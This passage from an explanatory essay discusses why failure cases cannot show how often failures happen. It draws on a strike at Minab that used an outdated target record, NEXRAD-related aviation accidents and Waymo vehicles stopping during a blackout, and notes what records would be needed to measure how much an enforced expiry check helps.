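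These cases don't show how often such failures happen. They became known because people died or streets were blocked, while nobody investigates an old target record that turns out to be correct. The numbers of outdated and incorrect records among the first 1,000 targets in Iran are unknown. Aviation Week counts 13 accidents in which the NTSB's analysis mentions NEXRAD, but gives no number of flights that used it safely or avoided a storm because of it.

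Waymo's figures come closest to a rate, but they are easy to misuse. Dividing 1,600 stops by 7,000 crossings gives about 23%, but some stops may have happened in ordinary traffic jams, and several may involve the same car or junction. Even an accurate rate for that evening would describe only one fleet in one unusually large blackout.

The causes are also hard to separate. At Minab, the old record, the unconnected note, the rushed schedule and the missing civilian-harm review all preceded the same strike, and researchers can't tell from one case which of these, if corrected, would have been enough to prevent it. To estimate how much an enforced expiry helps, they would need records of every time such a check allowed or blocked an action, including the many times when nothing went wrong.
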